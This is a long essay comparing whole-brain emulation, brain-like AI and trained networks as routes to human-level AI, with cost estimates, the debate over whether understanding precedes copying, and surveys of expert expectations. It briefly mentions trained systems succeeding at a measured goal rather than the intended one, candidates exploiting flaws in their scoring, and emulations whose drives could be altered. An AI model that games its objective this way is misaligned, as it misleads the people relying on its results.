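If modules reduced every requirement a thousandfold, as a simple reading of Bostrom's argument suggests, the cost would fall from $40,000 an hour to $40. But Bostrom guessed that memory would shrink only about tenfold. The emulation needs enough chips to meet whichever requirement is larger, so the cost depends almost entirely on memory.

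| Reduction from modules | Chips needed for processing | Chips needed for memory | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,000 | 20,000 | $40,000 |
| Processing 1,000-fold, memory unchanged | 5 | 20,000 | $40,000 |
| Processing 1,000-fold, memory 10-fold | 5 | 2,000 | $4,000 |
| Processing 1,000-fold, memory 100-fold | 5 | 200 | $400 |
| Both 1,000-fold | 5 | 20 | $40 |

Under Bostrom's guess, the emulation would still cost $4,000 an hour, far more than a human engineer does. The hundredfold reduction in memory from the 2008 roadmap would lower that to $400 an hour.

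Memory is harder to reduce than processing because a program can calculate less often but must still store what the synapses have learned. The network that Wang and colleagues trained on mouse visual cortex suggests roughly how much memory could be saved. It keeps 512 weights for each neuron, or about one kilobyte at two bytes each, while a human neuron's synapses, around 2,000 on average, would take 20 kilobytes at ten bytes each. That would be a twentyfold saving, not counting the memory for the network's shared core. But the network reproduces only part of each neuron's activity and cannot learn, so a faithful module would probably need more memory.

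Other assumptions could raise or lower the result. Simulating lasting synaptic change would require storing extra numbers for each synapse, perhaps doubling the memory and the cost. Engineers might save memory by deleting very weak synapses, if the brain turns out not to need them. Newer chips have more memory but cost more to rent; Zanichelli and colleagues mention one with 288 gigabytes.

Memory also limits how many copies a machine could run. If processing were the only constraint, the computer that ran the first emulation could run 1,000 copies once it used modules. If modules reduced memory use tenfold, it could run ten. Copies of the same person could share one set of stored connections until they formed new memories, after which each would need its own set.

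The idle processors could instead make the emulation think faster. In the $4,000 case, 2,000 chips would be doing the work of five, so they could compute about 400 times faster, but communication would limit the speed before that. At 100 times human speed, the ordinary simulation would have one microsecond for each step, about as long as a single message takes to travel between machines. Modules that exchanged summaries only every ten milliseconds of brain time would have 100 microseconds between exchanges. If the modules could run at 100 times human speed, an hour of the emulation's thought would cost $40 after all.

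## Whether a brain must be understood before it can be copied

Bostrom's dependency argument says that a whole brain will be emulated before researchers develop less computationally demanding substitutes for its modules. Several later writers, including Bostrom himself, have defended something close to the reverse. They expect researchers to learn what many parts of the brain do long before anyone can emulate a whole one, and they think this knowledge would be enough to build a human-equivalent AI that isn't a copy of any particular person.

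Eth (2017) lists emulation and brain-like AI as separate paths to human-level AI. The understanding-first argument connects the two:

1. Engineers cannot make an emulation work until they know what most parts of the brain are for.
2. Anyone who knows this can write programs that do the same jobs, without scanning a person and without copying biological detail that makes no difference to the result.
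3. Writing those programs takes less time than finishing the emulation, so brain-like AI comes first.

Most of the dispute is about step 1.

### Circuits that were hard to rebuild from their cells

In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (2023), Steven Byrnes imagines the source code of two brain emulations. The first, made by copying a brain without understanding it, is an enormous list of neurons with their properties and connections. The second, made by engineers who understand how the brain works, looks like an unusually complicated machine-learning program, with readable learning algorithms and variables with names like "value function". The second emulation needs a brain scan only to supply what a particular person has learned. Byrnes is fairly optimistic about this approach and doubts that anyone can make the first one work.

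One of his examples is breastfeeding. While an infant suckles, certain neurons in the hypothalamus, at the base of the brain, fire together in a burst every few minutes. Each burst sends a pulse of the hormone oxytocin into the blood, which releases milk. A programmer who knew only this could imitate the cells with a timer. Gareth Leng and other physiologists took decades to produce the bursts from a model of the individual neurons, because the cells had no synapses or electrical contacts with one another that could synchronise them. In Leng's 2008 model, the neurons release oxytocin and other chemicals from their dendrites, which neuroscientists usually treat as inputs, and the chemicals drift to neighbouring cells.

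Another example is slow chemistry. Animals that fall ill some hours after eating an unfamiliar food learn to avoid it. Adaikkan and Rosenblum found that a new taste starts two molecular processes in one area of the cortex after 15 to 30 minutes. One lasts until about three hours after the taste and the other until about eight. An experimenter who assumed that these neurons' responses depend only on the last few seconds would see them respond differently to the same input for no apparent reason. An emulated person could live without taste aversion, but Byrnes suspects that similar processes make an idea from three hours ago easier to use than one from the day before, and an emulated scientist would need that ability.

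Byrnes also cites a circuit of about 30 neurons that drives a lobster's stomach. Researchers have had its wiring diagram for decades and still can't fully explain how it works. This example is weaker, because an emulation only has to behave like the circuit, even if nobody can say why it does.

The oxytocin case can also support the other side. The model built by Leng's group didn't produce bursts until it included the release of chemicals from the cells' dendrites. On this reading, the physiologists needed to know more about the parts. But they knew something was missing only because they had already seen the bursts in real cells. If they had been copying an unfamiliar piece of brain from a scan, they might have thought a model without bursts was finished.

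### Koene on testing a copy

Randal Koene, the neuroscientist who proposed the term "whole brain emulation" in 2000, has moved towards this view. In a 2014 interview with Luke Muehlhauser, he recommended drawing a box around a piece of brain, deciding which signals matter, and finding a function that turns the incoming signals into the outgoing ones. An engineer who does this for a computer chip records the ones and zeros and ignores the heat. Koene took Berger's hippocampal device as his model. He expected that once researchers had fitted functions to many boxes, they would notice which ones recurred and build efficient processors for those. This approach is close to Bostrom's modules and does not require an emulated brain.

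In that interview Koene also asked whether having a good model of something counts as understanding it, and observed that biologists increasingly treat it that way. If it does, step 1 is true but nearly trivial, because copying a brain successfully would itself count as understanding it.

In a later podcast interview, Koene called his earlier emphasis on the underlying mechanisms "a bit naïve". That emphasis assumes that researchers collect the right data, choose the right model and correctly convert the data into the model, and they have to test each of these assumptions. To check that a model works like a human hippocampus, they must know a good deal about how a human hippocampus works. They can then ask whether the model is a particular person's hippocampus. They don't need to understand what is special about that person, because the scan supplies that information.

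Koene's point about testing is convincing, but researchers could know enough to test an emulation without knowing enough to build brain-like AI. A mechanic can tell that an engine is misfiring without being able to design an engine. Similarly, researchers might know dozens of things a healthy hippocampus does, enough to reject a bad copy, and still be unable to write a program that does them. Byrnes agrees with Koene's conclusion, but mainly because he thinks emulation is much harder than brain-like AI.

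In *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, Byrnes argues that brains probably do some useful things in ways that are, for practical purposes, inscrutable. He compares them to an electronic circuit that Adrian Thompson produced in the 1990s by simulated evolution, which worked in ways that were very hard to explain. An emulation has to reproduce every such trick that affects the person's behaviour, but the designer of a brain-like AI can leave a trick out and do the job another way. So the understanding-first argument requires only that people understand the main learning algorithms before they have pinned down everything else.

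### Yudkowsky and Bostrom on spillover

Eliezer Yudkowsky had made a similar argument more than a decade earlier, after workshops that followed one of the Singularity Summits, a series of conferences on advanced AI. He reported that everyone at the workshops wished uploads could come before other kinds of AI. But he wrote that uploading is a difficult technology "whose easier prerequisites branch into unFriendly AI", meaning AI that doesn't share human values. He argued that neuroscientists would learn enough to build a brain-like machine before they could copy a person, and that the machine would have neither a human upbringing nor accurate human emotions.

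Bostrom took this position in a 2014 article for The Conversation. He wrote that emulation requires very sophisticated technology but no deep theoretical breakthrough. He expected the first emulations to be crude and to produce "a distorted human-ish mind". Even before they arrived, he wrote, the work would "probably spill over into neuromorphic AI", his term for brain-like AI.

In his 1997 paper, by contrast, the saving in computing power had to wait. In 2014 he was writing about knowledge, and he expected emulation research to produce useful knowledge before a whole brain had been emulated. He didn't claim that this knowledge would let anyone replace pieces of cortex with accurate substitutes that need less computing power. A programmer could take a few principles from the brain and ignore the "messy biological details", so the result might not replace any module. The two positions are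 therefore compatible, especially since the brain-like learning machine he described in 1997 was already meant to work without biological realism.

Bostrom's version is also easier to defend than step 1. Spillover can happen even if emulation needs no understanding of the whole brain, as long as people trying to copy brains learn something useful.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, similarly thought it somewhat unlikely that emulation itself would come first. He was replying to Katja Grace in her *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* (2014), an online discussion of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Grace had observed that most technologies improve in small steps, but that emulation might be an exception because its makers would in effect steal a finished design. She compared it to picking the lock on a room full of advanced nanotechnology, where slightly better lockpicks suddenly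 yield a great deal. Christiano answered that there is a continuum between copying a brain in detail and borrowing its principles, and that researchers would be using what they had learned to improve other AI long before an emulation was cheap enough to replace human workers. But he allowed that if scanning and computing advanced quickly while neuroscience stayed poor, the first emulation could cause a very large jump.

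### The case for copying first

Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap assumes that engineers could copy a brain without knowing how its parts together produce thought. They would still need a database of the brain's low-level structure and the rules by which each part changes from moment to moment.

A computer program can be copied without being understood. Byrnes gives the example of a program file that factors large numbers. Anyone can copy and run it, but an expert might need weeks to work out its method from the machine code. Similarly, the makers of today's large language models can duplicate every weight exactly without being able to explain most of what the weights do. But these copies work because people know exactly how a processor carries out each instruction, and nobody knows the rules for a neuron that well.

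Robin Hanson expects people to learn to model "small brain units." In 1994, *If Uploads Come First* asked what would follow if they did so before they could build human-level AI. In his book *The Age of Em*, which Byrnes quotes at length, Hanson argues that evolution built brains to process signals reliably, so the few physical quantities that carry signals should be well isolated from everything else in the cell. Spikes are especially easy to identify, though neuropeptides in worms and flies carry signals without them. Hanson cites artificial ears and eyes as evidence, but the eyes have worked far less well than the ears. He allows up to a thousand years for people to learn to model brain units.

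*Brains Simpler Than Brain Cells?* compares emulation with ordinary AI. Ordinary AI needs a working model of nearly everything useful that a whole brain does, while emulation needs only a model of what a cell does for the brain, which is to take in signals, change its internal state and send signals out. Emulation also needs scans and computers, but simpler cells would make both easier. So which arrives first depends mainly on whether cells or minds are easier to model.

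A brain can't be simpler than the cells it contains, but people might still find a simple model of a mind before a simple model of a cell. Hanson says this would require both that human-level intelligence can be built in a far simpler way than the one evolution found, and that the cells evolution used are too complicated for any clever modeller to simplify much. He finds this combination odd, because evolution searched hard for simpler and less resource-intensive versions of its own design. A commenter on the essay disputes the wheel as an example of a simple solution that evolution missed, arguing that people made little use of wheels until about a thousand years ago and that legs were far more useful until recently.

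Emulators must characterise each kind of component in the brain, while people who want to understand the brain must work out its functional circuits. Hanson's argument seems to work only if there are far fewer kinds of component than circuits. Byrnes's strongest reply is that the two numbers may be about equal, because the brain is full of peculiar components. In the thalamus, for example, some synapses join three neurons instead of two, and one of the three sends its output through a dendrite. The number of circuits can't be much more than a few thousand, because about 20,000 protein-coding genes have to specify the brain's algorithms and build the rest of the body as well.

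That limit is only a rough guess, since one gene can play a part in many circuits. But the reply suggests that both sides could measure whether new types of neuron can be described by changing a few settings in a standard model. If they can, N is small and Hanson's case improves, whereas Byrnes's improves if each type needs its own chemistry. The uploading plan Byrnes was responding to also depends on this. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* proposes marking receptors in expanded tissue with combinations of fluorescent labels, and says the plan is most likely to fail because researchers can't label enough kinds of protein.

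Failures to emulate the worm, another of Byrnes's eight examples, are less relevant than they look. The worm has few neurons of each type, and Koene said in 2014 that each neuron does such a sophisticated job on its own that the worm's 302 neurons are more like 302 brain regions than 302 human neurons. So N is unusually large for such a small nervous system.

Copying behaviour directly might also avoid the question. A commenter on Byrnes's essay had belonged to a workshop group on "Lo-Fi Uploading", which proposed filling a mouse's cage with cameras and sensors and training a network to control an identical virtual mouse. A second network would learn to predict the first one's settings from brain scans. Strictly speaking, this needs no neuroscience. Byrnes objected that a similar proposal for people would miss any memory that never came up, as a model trained on a diary would. The scans are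 meant to supply those memories, but nobody has shown that a network can learn to read a memory from a scan.

### Whether trained networks answer Hanson

Hanson wrote his essay when artificial systems could do only a small range of human tasks. As of December 2026, networks trained on data can do many kinds of intellectual work, and nobody has emulated a mouse brain. His argument has therefore been a poor forecast of whether brain emulation or another route to AI would come first.

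Hanson's reasoning about complexity has held up better. Engineers found a fairly simple training procedure, but the networks it produces are complicated, with billions of weights that nobody could have written by hand. Hanson treated the simplicity of intelligence as one question, but whether the recipe is simple and whether the finished product is simple are separate questions. Evolution's solution may be similar, since Byrnes's argument from the number of genes also implies a short recipe followed by a lot of learning. If so, evolution didn't overlook a much simpler design.

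Unlike evolution, the networks could also learn from text and pictures that human brains produced, so they pick up some results of the design Hanson thought hard to beat. The commenter who described the virtual mouse calls such a network a partial copy of the human visual system, made by training on people's descriptions of images.

Companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars on AI, while emulation is still a tiny field, so networks could have come first even if modelling cells were the easier problem. Hanson's narrower bet, that cells are simpler to model than whole brains, is therefore still open. The success of networks is also only weak support for the understanding-first argument. Under that argument, knowledge of the brain will lead to AI, but most of the methods behind recent networks came from engineering and mathematics.

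### How both orders can be right

Bostrom's 1997 claim and the understanding-first argument seem to contradict each other because both are about modules. But they concern different achievements:

- **Understanding:** study of brain parts → a rough account of what a module does → programs that do similar jobs → brain-like AI
- **Cheap replacement:** models of cells and a scan → a costly emulation → tests of many shortcuts → cheap modules that leave the person unchanged

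Researchers can understand a module, such as the retina, and still be unable to build a replacement that is accurate and needs little compute. Engineers can also reduce the compute a module needs without understanding it, by skipping idle synapses or automatically fitting point neurons to detailed ones.

Understanding might therefore come first and lead to brain-like AI, while accurate and computationally efficient modules still had to wait for a whole brain to test them on. Both claims would then be partly true. Bostrom's would be right about emulations but wrong about human-equivalent AI in general, because a brain-like machine needs modules that work together, and these don't have to match anyone's cortex. The oxytocin timer is good enough for such a machine, but it would be a poor substitute in an emulation if the real cells' chemicals also affected neighbouring cells in ways the timer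 didn't reproduce.

### Whether emulation research speeds up AI

For people who worry about AI, whether emulation arrives before other forms of advanced AI affects which research to fund. Anna Salamon (2011), in *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, reports an informal poll at a 2009 workshop, where the vast majority thought emulation would be a safer route to advanced AI. Emulation appeals because a copy of a trustworthy person should also be trustworthy. But participants in a workshop after the 2011 summit tentatively concluded that humanity should not speed up emulation, mainly because doing so would bring machine superintelligence sooner. One reader asked whether the same reasoning also counts against all AI research.

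In 2026 a critic of emulation research extended the objection, arguing that work toward a whole brain will produce partial emulations, such as an accurate model of one neuron or a working mouse cortex. AI companies could enlarge these and train them for other purposes. The critic thinks that solving the whole problem would be very good, but that solving between 5 and 95 percent of it would be harmful, and that a typical project will end up in that range. Filling gaps in the data with machine learning increases the danger, in the critic's view, because the training rewards whatever works, whether or not it is human. A single secret project could avoid the danger in principle, but the critic doubts that one could stay secret for long enough.

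In the discussion that followed, someone objected that engineers can already read every activation in a large language model and have learned little about intelligence from it, so a copied mouse brain might teach them just as little. The critic answered that companies wouldn't need to learn anything from the copy, because they could use it as a component and train the rest of the system around it. That depends on a piece of copied cortex being better than the networks they already have, and nobody knows whether it is.

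Byrnes agrees that a project described only as "emulation research" is probably harmful, but he wants much more mapping of the brain's connections. He bases this view on a two-part model of the brain, in which the cortex and a few other regions run large learning algorithms, while the hypothalamus and brainstem contain the innate drives, including those that make people care about one another. He would like scientists to understand the drives first, because otherwise someone may build a powerful learner without knowing how to make it compassionate.

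He argues that a wiring map would help more with the drives. In the cortex, it mainly records what an animal has learned and reveals little about how it learned. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain a few thousand distinct groups of neurons, and laboratories carefully characterise about ten of them a year. At that rate the work would take centuries, so a map showing which groups deserve attention could save a lot of time. He also thinks mapping is the slow and expensive first step of any emulation, whether or not the brain is understood. If a human map already existed when brain-like AI arrived, emulation might soon follow.

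He thinks brain-like AI would follow emulations within a couple of years at most, unless someone kept the methods secret. People who understood an emulation well enough to build it could also give it ten times as much cortex, or replace its drives with a wish to raise a company's share price. For safety, he would prefer a copy that nobody could understand or modify, but he regrets that he can't see how to make one.

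*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026) tries to put a number on the harm. Its rough calculation, made with the help of an AI model, assumes that neuroscience contributes 3 percent of AI progress and that $100 million equals about 7 percent of a year's spending on the relevant neuroscience:

0.03 × 0.07 × 365 days ≈ 0.8 days

So the money would bring advanced AI forward by about a day, with a range of 0.2 to 4 days. The 3 percent comes partly from a list of important advances in machine learning. Neuroscience strongly influenced the original idea of a neural network and the image-recognition networks of 1989, but it had little or no influence on most of the later advances, including the design behind large language models.

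The critic could fairly reply that an average is the wrong measure, since emulation projects study the parts of the brain that produce intelligence. If their money were ten times as useful to AI as other neuroscience spending, $100 million would be worth about eight days. A project large enough to come near a human emulation would also cost far more. The same formula gives two to three months for $10 billion, even without assuming the money is ten times as useful, but it is meant for small additions to a field and becomes unreliable at that size.

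The benefits of $100 million in funding are about as small. The same essay estimates that it would shorten the wait between human-level AI and emulation by at most nine days. There is little support for either the hope that funding at this scale will bring emulations in time or the fear that it will bring dangerous AI much sooner.

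## Networks trained on data, and how the routes compare

The leading AI systems of December 2026 learn by backpropagation, a method that Bostrom doubted in 1997. An engineer gives the network an input and compares its output with the right answer. The algorithm then works backwards through the layers, calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, and changes every weight slightly:

new w = w − η · ∂E/∂w

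Here E is the error, ∂E/∂w is how fast the error grows as the weight w increases, and η is a small number that sets the step size.

Bostrom thought this method worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but "doesn't scale well", because training time seemed to rise dramatically with size. It also needs a signed error for each output neuron, showing whether the output was too high or too low and by how much. He couldn't see where such detailed feedback would come from, except in specialised tasks with clear answers.

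Ordinary text turned out to supply it. A language model has one output for every token, a word or piece of a word, that could come next. Suppose the input is "The capital of France is" and the model gives Paris a probability of 0.2 and Lyon 0.1. The text continues with Paris, so the right values are 1 for Paris and 0 for Lyon, and the errors are −0.8 and +0.1. Every other token gets an error too, and nobody has to label the text.

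Scaling was also more manageable than Bostrom feared. Training takes about six operations for each weight and each token of text, so a network with ten times as many weights needs ten times as much computation, or a hundred times as much if the amount of text grows in proportion. Graphics processors and very large budgets made even this steep increase affordable.

Bostrom was right that methods needing less human input would beat systems like CYC. But he expected more from learning rules closer to the brain's, and noted that backpropagation is biologically unrealistic. He also thought the brain must learn partly from reward, and AI developers now use something similar. After training a model on text, they have it attempt problems and reinforce whatever led to answers that pass a check.

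### What the networks can do, and what counts as human-equivalent

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reports that he found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof fills 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

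*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., October 2026) ran a broader test in physics, giving OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished research calculations that would each typically take a world expert about a day or less. The model got 49 right, at an average cost of under three dollars each.

The networks do less well on messier work. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI (November 2026) estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46 percent of the research tasks it gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026) see a "growing chasm" between tasks with verifiable answers and open-ended ones. The training method probably explains part of this gap. Developers can train a model on huge numbers of proofs because a checker can test each one automatically,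 but nobody has an automatic test for whether a research question was worth asking.

Whether such systems are human-equivalent depends on the definition, and Bostrom's paper defines superintelligence but not human-equivalent AI. The usual term today is artificial general intelligence, or AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) defines it as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level in a wide range of fields. A stricter standard requires machines to outperform people at every task. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for meeting that standard and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Both forecasts predate the results above, but the 69-year gap suggests how much the wording matters. Wording isn't the only source of disagreement, since Sarma and colleagues note that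 people in the same organisations, looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

The proof and the physics results show that a machine can do expert intellectual work without copying a brain or using its learning rules. Human-equivalent AI already exists if it only has to match experts on hard, well-defined problems, but it doesn't yet exist if it has to do everything a scientist does in a month, including deciding what to work on.

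### The computing needed to run a trained network

Bostrom's bounds of 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ ops apply to a human brain, but anyone can calculate a comparable figure for a trained network whose size is public. One such network is the flagship model of the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which released the weights for download in November 2026, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly all of them weights. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* scores the model 55 on an index of ten tests, against a median of 27 for similar models, and measures its output at 77 tokens per second.

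Each parameter that helps to produce a token takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition. If every parameter took part, the model would need

2 × 2.8 × 10¹² × 77 ≈ 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second

The real figure is probably much lower, because models this large usually use only a small share of their parameters for each token. Kimi K2, which Moonshot released in 2025, used about 3 percent. If the newer model used the same share, it would need about 1.3 × 10¹³ operations per second.

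Running the model takes between about one-eighth and four times Bostrom's lower bound. Even the higher figure is less than 1/200 of his upper bound. Both figures fall within the range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ that Carlsmith derived from the brain's parts.

This comparison is loose. Unlike a brain, the model doesn't control a body or keep learning while it works. The figure of two operations per parameter also leaves out attention, the step that uses information from earlier tokens, which takes more computation as the text gets longer. The model's 77 tokens per second is nearly 60 words, more than 20 times the speed of speech. At a speaking pace it would need about a twentieth of the computation per second, though much of its output is reasoning that a person would do silently.

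The routes differ more clearly in price. At one byte per parameter, the weights fit into the memory of 35 H100 chips, compared with roughly 20,000 for an emulation, and those 35 chips can serve many users at once. Artificial Analysis lists a price of $10 per million output tokens, so an hour of continuous writing costs about $2.80, plus a charge for the text the model reads. An hour of emulation would cost about $40,000, and would still cost $40 if modules reduced every requirement a thousandfold.

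Training takes additional computation, but developers do it only once for all copies. Suppose a network uses 84 billion parameters (3 percent of 2.8 trillion) for each token and learns from 30 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, training takes about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations. A brain running at Bostrom's two bounds would perform between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²⁵ operations in its first 20 years. Training the network therefore takes less computation than the upper figure but about 240 times more than the lower one. The network would learn from nearly 30,000 times as many words as a person would hear in 20 years, at 150 words a minute for 12 hours a day.

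### Five routes compared

| Route | What people must know | Data and hardware | How failure shows | What partial success yields | Progress by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-brain emulation | How each type of neuron and synapse behaves; perhaps also what circuits do | A scanned brain and many recordings; about 20,000 AI chips to run | Wrong activity with many possible causes, or slow changes in memory and character | Brain maps, animal models, components for other AI | Full maps of worm and fly; models of a few behaviours |
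| Brain-like AI | The brain's main learning rules and its layout at birth | Rich sensory experience; 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ ops by Bostrom's estimate | Poor learning, or good learning with the wrong drives | Ideas for other kinds of AI | No general system |
| Trained networks | A training method and a measurable goal | Trillions of words; around 10²⁵ operations to train, 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ per second to run | Confident errors, or success at the measured goal but not the intended one | A useful product at each size | Expert level on many well-defined tasks |
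| Hand-coded knowledge | Nearly everything the machine has to know | Decades of skilled labour; modest hardware | Obvious gaps wherever the rules run out | Reliable tools for narrow jobs | No general system |
| Simulated evolution | How to score candidates, and in what environment | Little recorded data; enormous numbers of trials | Candidates that exploit flaws in the scoring | Strange but working designs for small problems | No general system |

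Trained networks probably got ahead mainly because a partial success can be sold. A network half the size is a worse product, but people will still pay for it, and the income helps fund the next one. Half an emulated brain doesn't do half a person's work, but it may still be useful to companies building other kinds of AI, which is the main worry in *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*.

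Simulated evolution gives each candidate only one score, at the end of a trial, while backpropagation computes which way to adjust every weight at every token. Running one candidate brain for 20 years at Bostrom's lower bound takes 6 × 10²² operations. A million candidates in each of a thousand generations would take 6 × 10³¹, about four million times as much as the training run above. Shorter trials would take far less computation, but they could only select for abilities that show up quickly.

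Hand-coded rules failed to produce a general mind, but they are good for checking a mind's work. People wrote the logical rules at the core of Lean, and those rules let its community certify a 17-million-line proof within a day. Bostrom allowed in 2009 that a hybrid approach might succeed first. One such hybrid is a trained network that searches for proofs while a hand-written program rejects the invalid ones.

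### Whether a copied person would be safer

Many people who favour emulation hope that emulations would have human values. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* points out that people are the only known agents with general intelligence. They mostly explore new situations safely, understand what others mean and cooperate. An accurate copy should do the same, without anyone having to write human values down. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* imagines emulated people making themselves more intelligent and then "somehow" stopping other AI from killing everyone, but doesn't explain how.

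Humans aren't reliably safe, however. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* cites war, favouritism towards people close to us, and judgement that others can easily manipulate as evidence. Copying an exemplary person, such as Gandhi, wouldn't remove the problem, because the copy could change in new surroundings, just as identical twins can lead very different lives. The survey recommends copying the brain's strengths, such as robust perception and the ability to cooperate, and leaving out its known weaknesses.

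Small errors in the copy could change its character as well as its memory. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* points out that common antidepressants alter emotional processing and that a single change in one protein measurably affects how people think. Making the emulation much more intelligent would be a far bigger change than any of these, so starting with a trustworthy person seems unlikely to produce a trustworthy superintelligence.

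The essay also argues that even a perfect copy might not stay trustworthy in such unusual conditions. A person earns trust over decades of ordinary life, with a body, a family and colleagues who can object. A copy might have none of these, and might know that others could pause, edit or duplicate it.

According to the essay, trained networks have an advantage here because developers can see much more of what happens inside them and put more effort into testing them. This is only partly convincing, because an emulation is also software, and its makers could record every simulated spike. They would lack the years of practice that developers have had with language models, but if they emulated a well-known person, that person would have a long record of conduct, which a new AI model lacks.

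Cost also limits what emulated people could do. Each emulation would need 20,000 chips, so one percent of the world's AI chips in 2026 could run about 20 emulations, each thinking at up to five times human speed. Employing 100 living people would be far cheaper. The essay concludes that emulations could reduce the risk from AI mainly if governments halted other AI development until the emulations were finished.

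Schons began studying emulation mainly in the hope of making AI safer, but is now less certain that it would, because AI is advancing so quickly. *Digital people could make AI safer* makes a similar point about timing, but suggests that the research could be useful earlier through fast connections between brains and computers.

### What AI already does in tracing neurons

In his sentence about modules, Bostrom doesn't specify how human-equivalent AI would arrive. Trained networks already help to map brains, and if they reach human level first, they could also help to build both the modules and the whole-brain emulation.

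The first complete map of a fruit fly's brain took an estimated 33 person-years of proofreading. In *ConnectomeBench*, Brown, Kirjner and colleagues (2025) tested whether general-purpose AI models could do some of this work. They showed each model pictures of a traced fragment from three sides and asked whether it was one neuron, several neurons wrongly joined, a loose branch, a nucleus or another kind of cell. The best model scored 82 percent on mouse tissue and 53 percent on the fly, where guessing would give 20 to 25 percent. An image network trained for the task scored 59 percent on the mouse and 55 percent on the fly.

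The models were also fairly good at choosing which of two fragments continued a broken branch, with the best scoring about 80 percent. They were generally poor at detecting when software had joined two different neurons. Human experts did better overall. The models dated from early 2025 and had no special training in neuroscience, so current ones would probably score higher.

Specialised networks already do this work in real projects. The system in *Autoproof* (2025) learned from proofreaders' earlier decisions and attached about 200,000 fragments to neurons in the male fly map, saving about four person-years of work. *AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping* (Januszewski and Rieger, 2026) describes a Google network trained on 1,795 mouse axons to generate artificial ones, which experts couldn't tell from real ones. Adding the artificial axons to PATHFINDER's training data reduced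 its errors by 4.4 percent, which would save 157 person-years of proofreading on a whole mouse brain.

If 4.4 percent of the errors account for 157 person-years of work, all of them account for about 3,600. A human brain has some 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse's, so at the same rate it would need more than four million person-years. Januszewski and Rieger call human checking the most time-consuming step, and in September 2026 Google Research still considered mapping a human brain out of reach.

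### How soon emulation could follow AGI

AI could eventually take over all the proofreading, but it can't make cells grow faster. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates how long the physical work would take if AGI already existed:

- **Learning how neurons respond and change:** 3 to 12 months, because each batch of cultured neurons needs one to three months to mature.
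- **Testing the method on mouse brains:** 2 to 4 months, with time to correct at least one mistake.
- **Scanning a human brain:** 2 to 4 months.

Each step largely depends on the one before, so together they take 7 to 20 months. According to the essay, emulation will probably arrive at least a year after AGI, and perhaps several years after. A three-month scan would need more than 60,000 microscopes. Manufacturers currently make a few hundred comparable instruments a year, though they could build more while the neuron experiments were running.

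The estimate assumes an AI that can do all the non-physical work, and someone willing to spend around $10 billion. Under a loose definition of AGI, the year may already have begun, but nobody is building thousands of microscopes. Schons is also sceptical that faster AI would speed up the whole project equally, because its dozens of steps depend on one another and on handling real tissue.

AI could fit and test thousands of small programs against existing recordings of modules without waiting for a whole-brain emulation, but it would still need new experiments for any tissue nobody has recorded. Alternatively, it could wait for a working emulation and train a smaller network to imitate each region, which is called distillation. According to the essay, this might be fairly quick if the brain divides cleanly into regions whose spikes can serve as training data. Imitating how a person's beliefs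 change over years would be much harder, because engineers might have to run the emulation for years to produce the data. That would also raise serious moral questions if the emulation is conscious.

There may be little commercial demand for either. Companies that can buy an hour of a trained network's work for a few dollars have no obvious reason to pay for cheaper emulations. Demand would have to come from people who want a particular person preserved, or from scientists who want to experiment on a brain without harming anyone. The scientists would have to show that the emulation itself can't be harmed.

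### What experts expect to come first

Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 experts in AI, philosophy, forecasting and related fields in early 2025. They asked about digital minds (computer systems capable of subjective experience), including what type the first one would be.

| Type of system | Chance that it could have experiences at all (median) | Chance that it will be the first digital mind (median) |
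|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning system | 70% | 50% |
| Brain simulation | 88% | 15% |
| Other, such as brain-inspired hardware | 85% | 10% |
| No digital mind is ever created | – | 20% |

The experts thought brain simulations were the type of system most likely, in principle, to be conscious, but they expected trained networks to become conscious first. Their reasons included the money going into machine learning and the failure of earlier brain simulation projects to deliver what they promised. Some expected AI to speed up emulation.

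Survey participants also gave a median probability of 27.5 percent that the first digital mind would arrive before AGI. Some expected AGI soon and emulation much later, and thought emulation could come first only if countries agreed to halt work on AGI.

This is indirect evidence about which route reaches human-level intelligence first, because a system can be highly capable without being conscious. Someone who thinks trained networks will never have experiences could expect AGI to come from a network but the first digital mind to be an emulated brain. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who consider digital minds likely or important. Only seven of the 67 respondents were professional forecasters, and their median probability of a digital mind by 2040 was 15 percent, compared with 50 percent among the experts in AI research and policy.
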